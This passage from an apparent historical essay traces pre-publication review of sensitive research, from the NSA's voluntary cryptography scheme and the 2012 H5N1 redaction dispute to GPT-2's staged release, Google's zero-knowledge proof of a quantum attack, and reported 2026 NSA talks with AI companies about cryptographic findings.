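By January 1988 authors had submitted more than 500 papers, according to Landau, but the NSA would no longer give exact numbers. It said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had withheld some work from publication at the agency's request.

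The following year an NSA spokeswoman said that the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, New York Times). If that rate also applied to the first 500 papers, the NSA had declined to approve about 35 of them, so "a small number" may have meant a few dozen. The percentage does not show how many of the unapproved papers were published anyway.

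It is also unclear when the scheme ended. The Study Group had proposed a two-year trial. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*, published by the computing society ACM in 1994, described the trial as still going after fourteen years, and the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described it as still in effect. But according to Stanford Magazine, the scheme worked for about a decade, and Inman recalled that it then "fell apart" because cryptography had found so many uses. Both accounts could be true if the NSA kept accepting papers after most authors had stopped sending them.

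### What two papers in 46 can show

The NSA objected to two of the 46 papers, or 4.3 per cent. With so few cases, its long-run rate of objection could have been quite different, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 15 per cent. If the long-run rate were 15 per cent, a batch of 46 papers would draw about seven objections on average, and two or fewer only about one time in 40. If the rate were 0.5 per cent, two or more objections would be about equally rare. The 7 per cent implied by the spokeswoman's figure is well inside the interval, so it does not show that the NSA had become stricter by 1989.

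The interval accounts only for chance variation. It applies to the whole field only if the 46 papers resembled the rest of the field's work, and there is no reason to think they did, because authors chose what to send. Wallerstein put the whole field at a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. In the year and a half or so between the Study Group's report and his count, they would have published at most about 150. On that estimate, the NSA saw roughly a third of the papers, or somewhat more, before publication and did not see about 100 others. The record is consistent with none of those others being dangerous, which would make the rate for the whole field about 1 per cent, but also with ten being dangerous, which would make it 8 per cent.

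The direction of the error is also unknown. A conscientious author might have sent only the paper that worried them, which would make the 4.3 per cent figure too high. An author who expected an objection might have withheld the paper, which would make the figure too low.

The figure also counts the NSA's objections, not the number of dangerous papers. NSA reviewers could miss things. According to an internal history quoted by Stanford Magazine, the agency had reviewed and approved the grant proposal that led to RSA, but Rivest had worded it so generally that the NSA "did not spot the threat". A finished paper is easier to judge than a proposal, but the most important ideas may still be the hardest to recognise. The NSA also had a reason to keep quiet about some papers it did recognise as important, since objecting would have shown the author that the result mattered. Outsiders cannot tell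 from the count how often that happened, if it ever did.

### Why some called it a failure and others a success

Pierce wrote in 1984 that the scheme "has failed", judging it by the NSA's own goal of uniform review, under which the agency would see every paper before publication. He quoted a description of the scheme as "all but officially ignored" by the researchers it was meant for. That description came from James Bamford's *The Puzzle Palace*, a book about the NSA published in 1982, when the scheme had barely started. It does not fit Wallerstein's count well, and it fits even less well with the later count of more than 80 papers submitted a year between 1982 and 1988.

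Higher participation would not have changed Pierce's verdict, though. He judged voluntary review by whether it guaranteed that the agency saw everything, and no scheme that lets authors decline can do that. His test is fair if a single missed paper could do most of the damage, as the NSA feared, but too strict if the aim was to catch some sensitive details with little burden.

ACM and the National Research Council asked instead whether the scheme had harmed research. Both concluded that the NSA had made few requests and that there had been no lasting chilling effect on research. These findings are less independent than they look, because the National Research Council cites the ACM report for its finding. The ACM report in turn relies on a 1988 article by Landau, its lead author, for what the NSA had requested, and her information about the number of changes came from the NSA. But the ACM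 panel included Whitfield Diffie, who was well placed to hear complaints from other cryptographers, so its judgement that researchers did not feel imposed upon deserves some weight.

Landau found that some computer scientists thought even voluntary submission discouraged research. Davida still opposed the review in 1989, when he told Markoff that the NSA had "bullied the academic community" and complained that America led the world in cryptographic research but had no products. Export controls on encryption probably explain the missing products better than a review that authors could ignore.

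Foley counts the scheme as a success because it replaced threats with cooperation. Landau gives an example of the resulting goodwill. When American computer scientists heard in 1987 about the Army's secrecy order on Shamir's work, several telephoned the NSA, which few cryptographers would have thought to do ten years earlier. Shamir later publicly thanked "the NSA guys" for helping to get the order lifted.

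The agency also benefited, even from papers it did not want to change. As Landau put it, finding out what the competition is doing is much easier if they send you their papers. Steven Aftergood, a specialist on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Stanford Magazine that voluntary review was the best arrangement anyone had been able to devise. That judgment is relative to the alternatives, most of which had embarrassed the government.

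None of these judgements rests on evidence that the scheme achieved its purpose of keeping useful findings from foreign governments. Assessing that would require knowing what authors cut or withheld, and whether foreign cryptographers found it anyway. The NSA might know some of this, but the published accounts do not contain it.

### Merkle's paper on the internet

By 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of the two students whose talks Hellman had given at Cornell, was working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and had written a paper called "A Software Encryption Function". IBM had designed DES for special chips, and it was slow on ordinary computers. Merkle estimated that an equally secure cipher designed for software could run five to ten times faster. He proposed two such ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and a hash function called Snefru.

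Khufu scrambles 64 bits of a message at a time:

1. It splits them into a left and a right half and mixes each half with part of the key.
2. The last eight bits of the left half pick one of 256 entries in a table, and Khufu combines that entry with the right half.
3. It rotates the left half to bring new bits into position, then swaps the two halves.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, normally at least 16 times, and changes to a new table after every eight rounds.
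5. It mixes in more of the key at the end.

Cryptographers call such tables S-boxes. Khufu generates its S-boxes from the user's key, so an attacker does not know what they contain. DES uses fixed, public S-boxes, but the rules its designers used to choose them were secret. Merkle argued in the paper that it would be better to publish such rules, partly to calm fears of a hidden weakness. According to Markoff, the NSA had restricted information about S-box design because of its connection with DES.

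Xerox showed the paper to government officials while seeking an export licence for a program. Its executives said the NSA then asked the company not to publish, but the NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper. If the executives were right, the request seems to have come through export licensing rather than the voluntary scheme, although the people involved did not clearly separate the two.

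John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, had obtained a copy of the paper from one of the colleagues Merkle had asked to comment on it. On 13 July 1989 he announced on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, that he was publishing it. Gilmore (1989) wrote in the announcement, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, that Merkle had telephoned that day to say Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal. By Gilmore's account, the NSA had threatened to take its business away from a division of Xerox. Xerox's vice president for research denied this to Markoff, saying the company had made a business decision that had nothing to do with pressure from the agency. Gilmore was passing on what he had heard, so the threat remains unproven.

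Gilmore first offered printed copies of the paper to anyone who sent $10, so that he could argue that it was already published and therefore exempt from export control. About twenty minutes later he posted the full text, which went to more than 8,000 sites around the world. He could not face criminal charges, and Xerox said it would not sue. Merkle, who had not asked Gilmore to post the paper, wrote to the sites to say that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

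Under the Study Group's procedure, an author who disliked the NSA's advice could publish anyway. Merkle did not have that option because his employer decided whether to publish his work. Employers with government contracts have more to lose than professors do, and a request the employer is free to refuse may still leave the researcher with no choice.

The request came too late in any case. Gilmore wrote that Xerox had been handing out the paper without conditions for several months before the NSA heard of it. By then, keeping it secret required the cooperation of every reader who had a copy. By 1989 any one of them could reach many people with just a computer account, without the journal or newspaper they would have needed in 1981.

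### How long secrets lasted inside governments and companies

Discoveries stayed secret longer when an organisation withheld them from the start and its staff were bound to silence. Even then, outsiders sometimes made the same discoveries quite soon.

James Ellis at GCHQ showed in 1970 that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key, about six years before Diffie and Hellman did. His colleague Clifford Cocks found the method now called RSA in 1973, four years before the researchers it is named after. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found the Diffie-Hellman key exchange in 1974, two years before Diffie and Hellman. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but others had published the same ideas by about 1977, so for the last twenty years the secrecy mostly hid who had been first.

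GCHQ had also missed many of the discovery's uses. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that the British did not see it as a way to solve the problem of distributing keys and did not think of digital signatures. Problems that were obvious to anyone trying to protect business messages did not come up for people protecting an army, so secrecy kept the idea from the people most likely to see its uses.

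IBM's secret lasted longer. When its engineers designed DES, they knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and did not publish it. In this attack, the attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then compares the results.

Ciphers like DES mix in the key with an operation called XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, the messages 0110 and 0011 have a difference of 0101. Mixing in the secret key 1010 turns them into 1100 and 1001. Their difference is still 0101 because the key cancels out, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

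The S-boxes then change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. The attacker looks for a chain of likely changes that runs through nearly all the rounds, then guesses part of the key for the last round. A correct guess undoes that round, so the predicted difference turns up more often than with a wrong guess.

A designer who knows about the attack can choose S-boxes that make every such chain unlikely. In a made-up example, a predicted difference has a one-in-four chance of surviving each round, so it survives 15 rounds in about one pair of messages in a billion. If better S-boxes cut the chance to one in eight, it survives in one pair in 35 trillion, and the attacker needs over 30,000 times as many messages.

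Shamir and his colleague Eli Biham published the attack in 1990 in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attack could break a version of DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. For versions with up to 15 of the full cipher's 16 rounds, it was faster than trying all the keys.

DES had held up so well because its designers had built in safeguards against the attack from the beginning, around 1974, as Coppersmith explained for IBM in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. As a result, the attack needs more than 10¹⁵ bytes of text chosen by the attacker, which would take over 30 years to encrypt at a million bytes a second. The National Research Council adds that some of the changes the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened DES against this attack. Critics who suspected the agency of weakening the cipher were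 right about the short key but apparently wrong about the S-boxes, and for years the secrecy made it hard for them to tell.

This secret lasted about sixteen years, even though DES was public and many people were trying to break it. That is possibly because growing computer networks made key distribution an obvious problem for outsiders to work on, whereas nothing pointed them towards this attack. Publishing the rules for the S-boxes might have revealed the attack.

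The delay harmed other designers. In their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir wrote that cryptographers after DES had relied on ad hoc arguments with no theoretical justification. The attack worked on many of those cryptographers' designs, and Biham and Shamir applied it to Khafre and Snefru from Merkle's paper. Secrecy may have helped the NSA to read foreign messages, but it also left American designers building systems without a defence that IBM had known about since the 1970s.

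These two cases cannot establish how long secrets last on average. Historians know about them because outsiders found the same methods and the original discoverers later came forward. Methods that no outsider has found are still secret and cannot be counted. The cases do show that a lead of several years is possible when the few people who know a method are under orders to keep it secret, whereas Merkle's readers had made no such promise.

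### Inman and Hellman look back

By 2014 Inman thought open research had done less harm than he had expected, because there had been little demand for encryption. He told Stanford Magazine that the only early buyers apart from governments had been drug dealers. When strong systems eventually became available, he said, "you had a supply but no demand for it". Hellman added that even people who use strong encryption often make mistakes, such as choosing bad keys, that let an intelligence agency read their messages. The ACM panel had reached a similar conclusion in 1994. Foley quotes it as saying that, despite the progress in cryptography, the products of communications intelligence were "now better than ever".

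Voluntary review contributed little to this. Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA had published their main results before the scheme began, and the low demand that Inman described would have protected the NSA even without it. Export controls and weak standards probably also helped slow the spread of strong encryption. Inman had also come to worry that poor security outside government could gravely harm the country, and he cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter's design as proof. Hellman had made a similar argument to Stanford's lawyer in 1977.

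Hellman did not gloat, and he was troubled by how he had made up his mind during the dispute. He had stopped asking what was right and followed his ego, believing he would never have more influence on society. He realised this while watching *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary about the atomic bomb in which scientists tried to explain why they had kept working after Germany's defeat. He thought they had decided what they wanted to do and found the reasons afterwards, and that he had done the same. When he reconsidered his decisions in 2014, he said he would still have done most of what he did.

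## Publishing part of a result: redaction, staged release and controlled access

Partial disclosure means publishing some of a result, or only the fact that it exists, while holding back what others would need to reproduce it. Authors who hold back a method may still want some colleagues to have it, or want everyone to know that it exists. The voluntary scheme let the NSA ask an author to cut or delay material, but it made no provision for people who might need that material.

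Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, sort the choices into what researchers release (content), when they release it (timing) and who receives it (distribution). Redaction leaves out methods or data, an embargo or staged release changes the timing, and controlled access gives the sensitive part only to vetted people. Researchers can also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they have a result without revealing how they got it. The US Army tried to suppress an early version of this technique in 1987, and Google used a modern one in 2026.

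### Two papers on bird flu

By May 2012 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed 357 of the 604 people known to have caught it, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a briefing for Congress. It rarely passed between people. The US National Institutes of Health paid two groups to find out which genetic changes would help it spread among mammals. Both used ferrets, because flu spreads among them much as it does among people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin made a hybrid of bird flu and the 2009 pandemic strain, which passed between ferrets in separate cages but did not kill them. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam produced a bird flu virus that could also spread through the air, and found that five mutations were enough. In 2011 Kawaoka sent his paper to the British journal *Nature*,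 and Fouchier his to the American journal *Science*.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts on the misuse of biology, to read both papers. The board unanimously recommended that the authors publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December 2011. Board members called it "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences" in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

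The advice was not binding. The health department had paid for the research but had no authority over the journals, and it had failed to sway a journal over an earlier paper that raised security concerns.

The redacted papers were meant to warn health officials that the virus could become able to spread between mammals, without explaining how to produce such a virus. But the people tracking bird flu needed the details too, to look for the same mutations in samples from birds and patients. The government therefore promised a secure system for giving the full text to people with a legitimate need. *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government provided that system, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. On 20 January 2012, the authors and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this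 kind of experiment.

### Why nobody could share the full text selectively

The government had no such system, although researchers had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and seen that the government would need one, as Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported. On 16 and 17 February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to look for a practical solution. They asked who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, and how laboratories around the world could keep the text confidential. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system soon enough to be useful.

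They also doubted that redaction would hide much. The experiments used well-known techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details. Some scientists thought it was already too late to contain the details because flu researchers had shared them widely, according to *Too late to contain killer flu science, say experts*, a press report reposted by War Is Crime. The Geneva group preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

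Redaction could also have made it harder to track the virus. Countries where bird flu circulates supply samples under an international agreement that promises them a share of the benefits. Gottron and Shea warned that some of these countries might see restricted results as a breach of that agreement and become less willing to supply samples.

Export law added another obstacle. When the two groups agreed to limit who could see their papers, they lost the exemption for openly shared basic research, according to GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012). They then needed licences to discuss the details with colleagues abroad. Before the board could meet again in March, American and Dutch licences were needed so that foreign experts could read the revised papers. The experts saw only printed copies, which they had to hand back.

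### The board changes its mind

The board met on 29 and 30 March 2012, questioned the authors about their revised papers and heard a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper with some scientific corrections.

Members disagreed mainly about how dangerous Fouchier's modified viruses were. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought the viruses looked as dangerous as the original strain, and that the paper would help someone misuse the research in the near future. They also doubted the benefits, because the mutations found in a laboratory might not be the ones that arise in nature, and existing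 surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread.

New evidence about the virus explains part of the reversal, but the board had also lost its preferred option. One member, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, told reporters that officials had ruled out a system for sharing with only some people. Another, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", partly because no agency was willing to take it on. The board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so its vote does not show that members had turned against redaction. Both the majority and the minority still wanted a way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them.

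### The Dutch export licence

The American reversal did not free Fouchier to publish, because the Dutch government held that he needed an export permit to send the details outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. Fouchier thought his work was exempt as basic research, but he did not send the revised paper to *Science*. The journal would have had a First Amendment right to print the paper once he sent it.

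The Dutch government granted the licence on 27 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about eight months after the board first reviewed them. The Netherlands had subjected Fouchier's paper to the kind of compulsory pre-publication review that the NSA had wanted for cryptography but never obtained.

Fouchier challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch district court upheld it in September 2013, so similar studies would also need a licence. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling, holding that there had been no case to hear because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). Like the American suits over the hydrogen bomb article and encryption software, the case ended without settling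 the main question.

### From reviewing papers to reviewing experiments

The board thought that the search for danger should start before a manuscript was finished. As the board met in March 2012, the US government released a policy directing agencies to check regularly whether their research on certain pathogens and toxins could be misused, and to reduce the risks while the work was still under way.

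American policy in 2026 is based on an executive order that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. It suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, until the White House science office had replaced the previous year's oversight rules. The order works mainly through research funding and gives officials no general power to edit papers. If an experiment is never done, there are no methods to redact, but researchers also don't learn what it would have shown.

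### GPT-2 and the 2019 debate

The best-known early attempt at partial disclosure in AI involved a finished product rather than a method. In February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper but held back the full version of the model because of "concerns about malicious applications". GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can then write passages of its own. OpenAI feared that people would use it to impersonate others or to produce fake news and spam in bulk.

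OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. The smallest version, published in February, had 124 million parameters, the values that training adjusts. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. The delays gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to look for misuse and study how convincing the model's text was.

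In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 at 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. By this measure, most of the improvement was already public by August, so holding back the full model for three more months gave little extra protection. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

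This does not show that the delay worked. Perhaps GPT-2 was not useful enough to tempt anyone, or perhaps people misused it without being noticed. In August two recent Brown University graduates had released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had withheld the trained model and its data, but its paper explained the method well enough for anyone with the money and skill to train a similar one.

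OpenAI's decision divided AI researchers. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite one critic, Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way of creating hype. They trace the wider disagreement to different beliefs about three questions:

- How dangerous is misuse, compared with the danger of leaving control of AI to a few rich companies and countries?
- Does holding something back work, if another group will soon build and release it anyway?
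- Will later systems be dangerous enough that researchers should practise restraint now?

Someone who thought GPT-2 harmless could still support its staged release because of the last question. But such practice is useful only if people learn from it, and one company's experience with one model could teach them little. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted laboratories and journals to try different approaches and share the results. They also wanted established procedures for these decisions, partly so that a laboratory could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself.

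### Using a model without having a copy

The staged release ended with OpenAI publishing GPT-2's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and OpenAI cannot take them back. For GPT-3, its successor, announced in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights on its own computers, and customers sent in text and received the model's reply. This allowed OpenAI to vet applicants, watch for abuse and cut off accounts.

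This kind of controlled access avoids many of the problems that defeated the bird flu plan. A scientist who has read a secret method can repeat it to others, so the people running a sharing system would have had to trust every reader indefinitely. The user of a hosted model receives only its answers and has no copy of the model to pass on. One company can also run the whole system without first getting governments to agree on who deserves access.

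Hosting a model protects its weights but not the ideas behind them, so a rival that learns how the company trained it can train another. Outside researchers also need the company's permission to study the model, and some questions about how it works are hard to answer without the weights.

### How companies review their own staff's papers

Whether AI research is published often depends on the researcher's employer, as it did for Merkle at Xerox. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote Google's policy in 2019, which was generally to share research, but only after "reviewing the potential risks for abuse". Reviewers considered how large the benefits and harms might be, how much the work added to what was already available, and whether anything could reduce the risk. A company can also use this kind of safety review to protect its business.

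In March 2023 OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its report on GPT-4, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for staff to publish and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the laboratory was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's models look bad.

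A company that withholds research for safety should be able to name the misuse it fears, withhold only what would help with it, and explain what would make publication acceptable. If the motive is commercial, the company will hold back anything useful to a rival, however harmless. The staged release of GPT-2 fits the safety motive fairly well, because OpenAI named specific abuses and released more as evidence came in. The embargo at Google DeepMind, as the newspaper described it, fits the commercial one. The omissions from the GPT-4 report could fit either, since a training method may help both a competitor and someone building a dangerous system.

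Outsiders cannot measure how much the companies now withhold, because there is usually no public record of a paper that an internal reviewer stopped. Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that AI researchers often left out code, data or models even when nobody was worried about misuse.

### Google's proof of a quantum attack

Google's researchers faced this decision in 2026, some months before Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their own findings on encryption. Quantum computers can do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. A large enough one could solve the discrete logarithm problem, on which the Diffie–Hellman key exchange depends. Bitcoin and many other systems use a version of the problem based on repeatedly adding points on a curve instead of multiplying numbers. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break these systems, so the practical question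 is how large one would need to be.

About a year earlier, Craig Gidney of Google had found a way to reduce the resources needed for this attack roughly tenfold. He had published similar improvements before, but Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that this time he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". If some hardware companies did not replace their encryption in time, the details could help attackers more than defenders. The eventual compromise was to publish the resources the attack required, with a proof that the figure was correct, but not the method.

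Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published a new estimate on 31 March in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which is about a twentieth of the previous figure. A fast machine that had done part of the work in advance could find a secret key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it is recorded.

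Babbush and colleagues argued that the public needed the estimate, because people who overestimate the resources needed for an attack may put off the move to post-quantum cryptography. They compared their decision with normal practice in computer security, where researchers often keep a flaw quiet for a few months until users can fix it. Replacing the encryption in a cryptocurrency takes much longer. But a claim without evidence could cause a panic, and Google would have been asking readers to trust it, as the NSA had asked the Study Group to do.

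The proof concerned the most expensive part of the attack, a quantum circuit that adds two points on Bitcoin's curve. A circuit here is a list of operations, not a physical device. The proof worked as follows:

1. Google published a digital fingerprint of its secret circuit, so that it could not swap in another one later.
2. A program used the circuit itself to generate 9,024 random-looking test sums, which kept Google from simply picking easy ones.
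3. The program ran the circuit on each sum, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and operations.
4. Other software produced a short proof that the program had run correctly and that the circuit had passed within the stated limits. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

The tests can miss rare errors. A circuit that was wrong once in a thousand sums would have about one chance in 8,000 of passing every test. The attack can tolerate occasional errors, so the tests were good enough. The proof did not cover the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which also depends on assumptions about future hardware.

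A proof of this kind is also only as reliable as the program that does the checking. In April the security company Trail of Bits used flaws in Google's program to produce a false proof that passed verification (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google corrected the program, and the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims.

Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other teams to follow Google's example. The method suits researchers as well as defenders, because a fingerprint and a proof can establish who was first without the help from journals that Weisskopf's 1939 plan needed. A company can also use them to show that it is ahead without helping its rivals, so the choice of a zero-knowledge proof is weak evidence of motive. Gidney's account is better evidence that Google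 was worried about safety.

### A secret that lasted two months

In early June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in Rennes, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which gives full details of circuits much like Google's. His smaller circuit needs 1,192 qubits, compared with 1,175 for Google's, but it uses about 11 per cent fewer of the operations that take up most of the running time.

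Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and explained how Schrottenloher had done it. Quantum circuits share many parts, and four months before announcing the attack, Google had published a more compact way to multiply in a paper on a different problem. Schrottenloher worked it out from Google's earlier papers. To protect the secret, Google would have had to withhold that work too, although it had nothing to do with breaking codes.

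Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. He thought that announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because people know it exists, and lets criminals and governments know whom to threaten for the details. He concluded, "We should just publish openly." IBM's attack on ciphers had stayed secret far longer, but IBM had not announced that it existed.

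The announcement also led to public contests to improve on Google's circuit. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which more than 100 people used AI agents to search for better designs. Anyone could see the best entry so far and build on it, and a program checked each new entry. A circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of resource-intensive operations. By 26 July the best score was 86 per cent lower than the starting design's and less than half of Google's.

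The contest's rules made the task somewhat easier than the one Google had solved, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Long and colleagues adapted the winning design to work in a full attack, and that version still used slightly fewer qubits than Google's smaller circuit and less than two-thirds as many computationally demanding operations. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency that the attack threatens, co-wrote both Google's paper and the report on the contest.

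## Government first sight of findings made inside AI companies

In March 2026, Google's researchers chose which parts of their attack to publish. By December, the NSA was reportedly considering a rule that would require AI companies to show findings of this kind to the agency before showing them to others.

### Findings instead of manuscripts

Under the 1981 scheme, the NSA read papers that authors had finished and wanted to publish. A first look would apply earlier, as soon as a researcher or a model found something, so the agency would also see results that a company never meant to publish, such as those it keeps back for commercial reasons. The agency would also avoid having to keep pace with a journal's referees, which was one of the NSA's complaints about the 1981 scheme.

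An agency that learns of a weakness first can protect the government's own systems and warn other users. It can also use the weakness to read foreign messages until its targets learn of it. The US government uses an internal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a weakness or keep it for intelligence work. The cybersecurity expert Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the scales in this process "are tilted".

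A first look by the government, on its own, changes only the order in which people learn of a finding. Whoever made the finding can continue the research and may still publish later. The measures that journalists described in December 2026 were stricter because they combined a first look with security clearances, which limit who may do the research, and came after a pause in the research.

### From the summer to the warning of 2 December

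*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article of 6 December, reports that the Trump administration and AI companies began private talks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reportedly told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work. VandeHei named no sources for these claims.

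The dates of the pause also come from unnamed people. Two of them spoke to Reuters, whose 6 December story ran in Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. Both said that Google had nearly stopped its cryptography research in November, and that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. *The Information* had already reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused some of this work, and the *New York Times* had reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had acted at the NSA's request. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

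The government first spoke publicly on 2 December, when the NSA advised the owners of national security systems, which include those holding classified information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

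The same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the mathematical cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

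Eight technology companies endorsed a faster move, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" important and could not yet give all the details, as Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Prince advised organisations to assume that anything relying on RSA or elliptic curves, the method that protects Bitcoin, could be at risk, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply.

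### What Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

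The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had also planned to replace their own encryption in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

They defended the research without mentioning a pause, writing that they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time by finding weaknesses early. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Reuters took the statement, the closest either company came to objecting in public, as a hint of tension with the government.

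Anthropic had published other codebreaking research only days earlier, on 30 November. It concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum systems. The two companies said these papers had nothing to do with the undisclosed weaknesses. Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the quantum attack Anthropic published would need computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten the systems people use today. Anthropic thus published an attack that endangers nobody soon, but withheld findings that affect systems in use.

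In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed only part of what they had found. They said that the weaknesses exist, are mathematical and do not affect the post-quantum standards, but unlike Google in March, they gave outsiders nothing to check. Gidney had warned after Google's announcement that news of a hidden solution draws people to work on the problem. The companies and the government apparently accepted this risk because users would not replace their encryption without a reason.

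### The rules reported on 6 December

Reuters' two sources said that the NSA was considering these measures and had shared its proposals with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a US government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted codebreaking.

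Reuters could not establish whether the government meant these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The legal basis is also unclear, because the government cannot ordinarily classify what a company discovers with its own money and without secret material. Private employees who need clearances usually need them because they work on government projects. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

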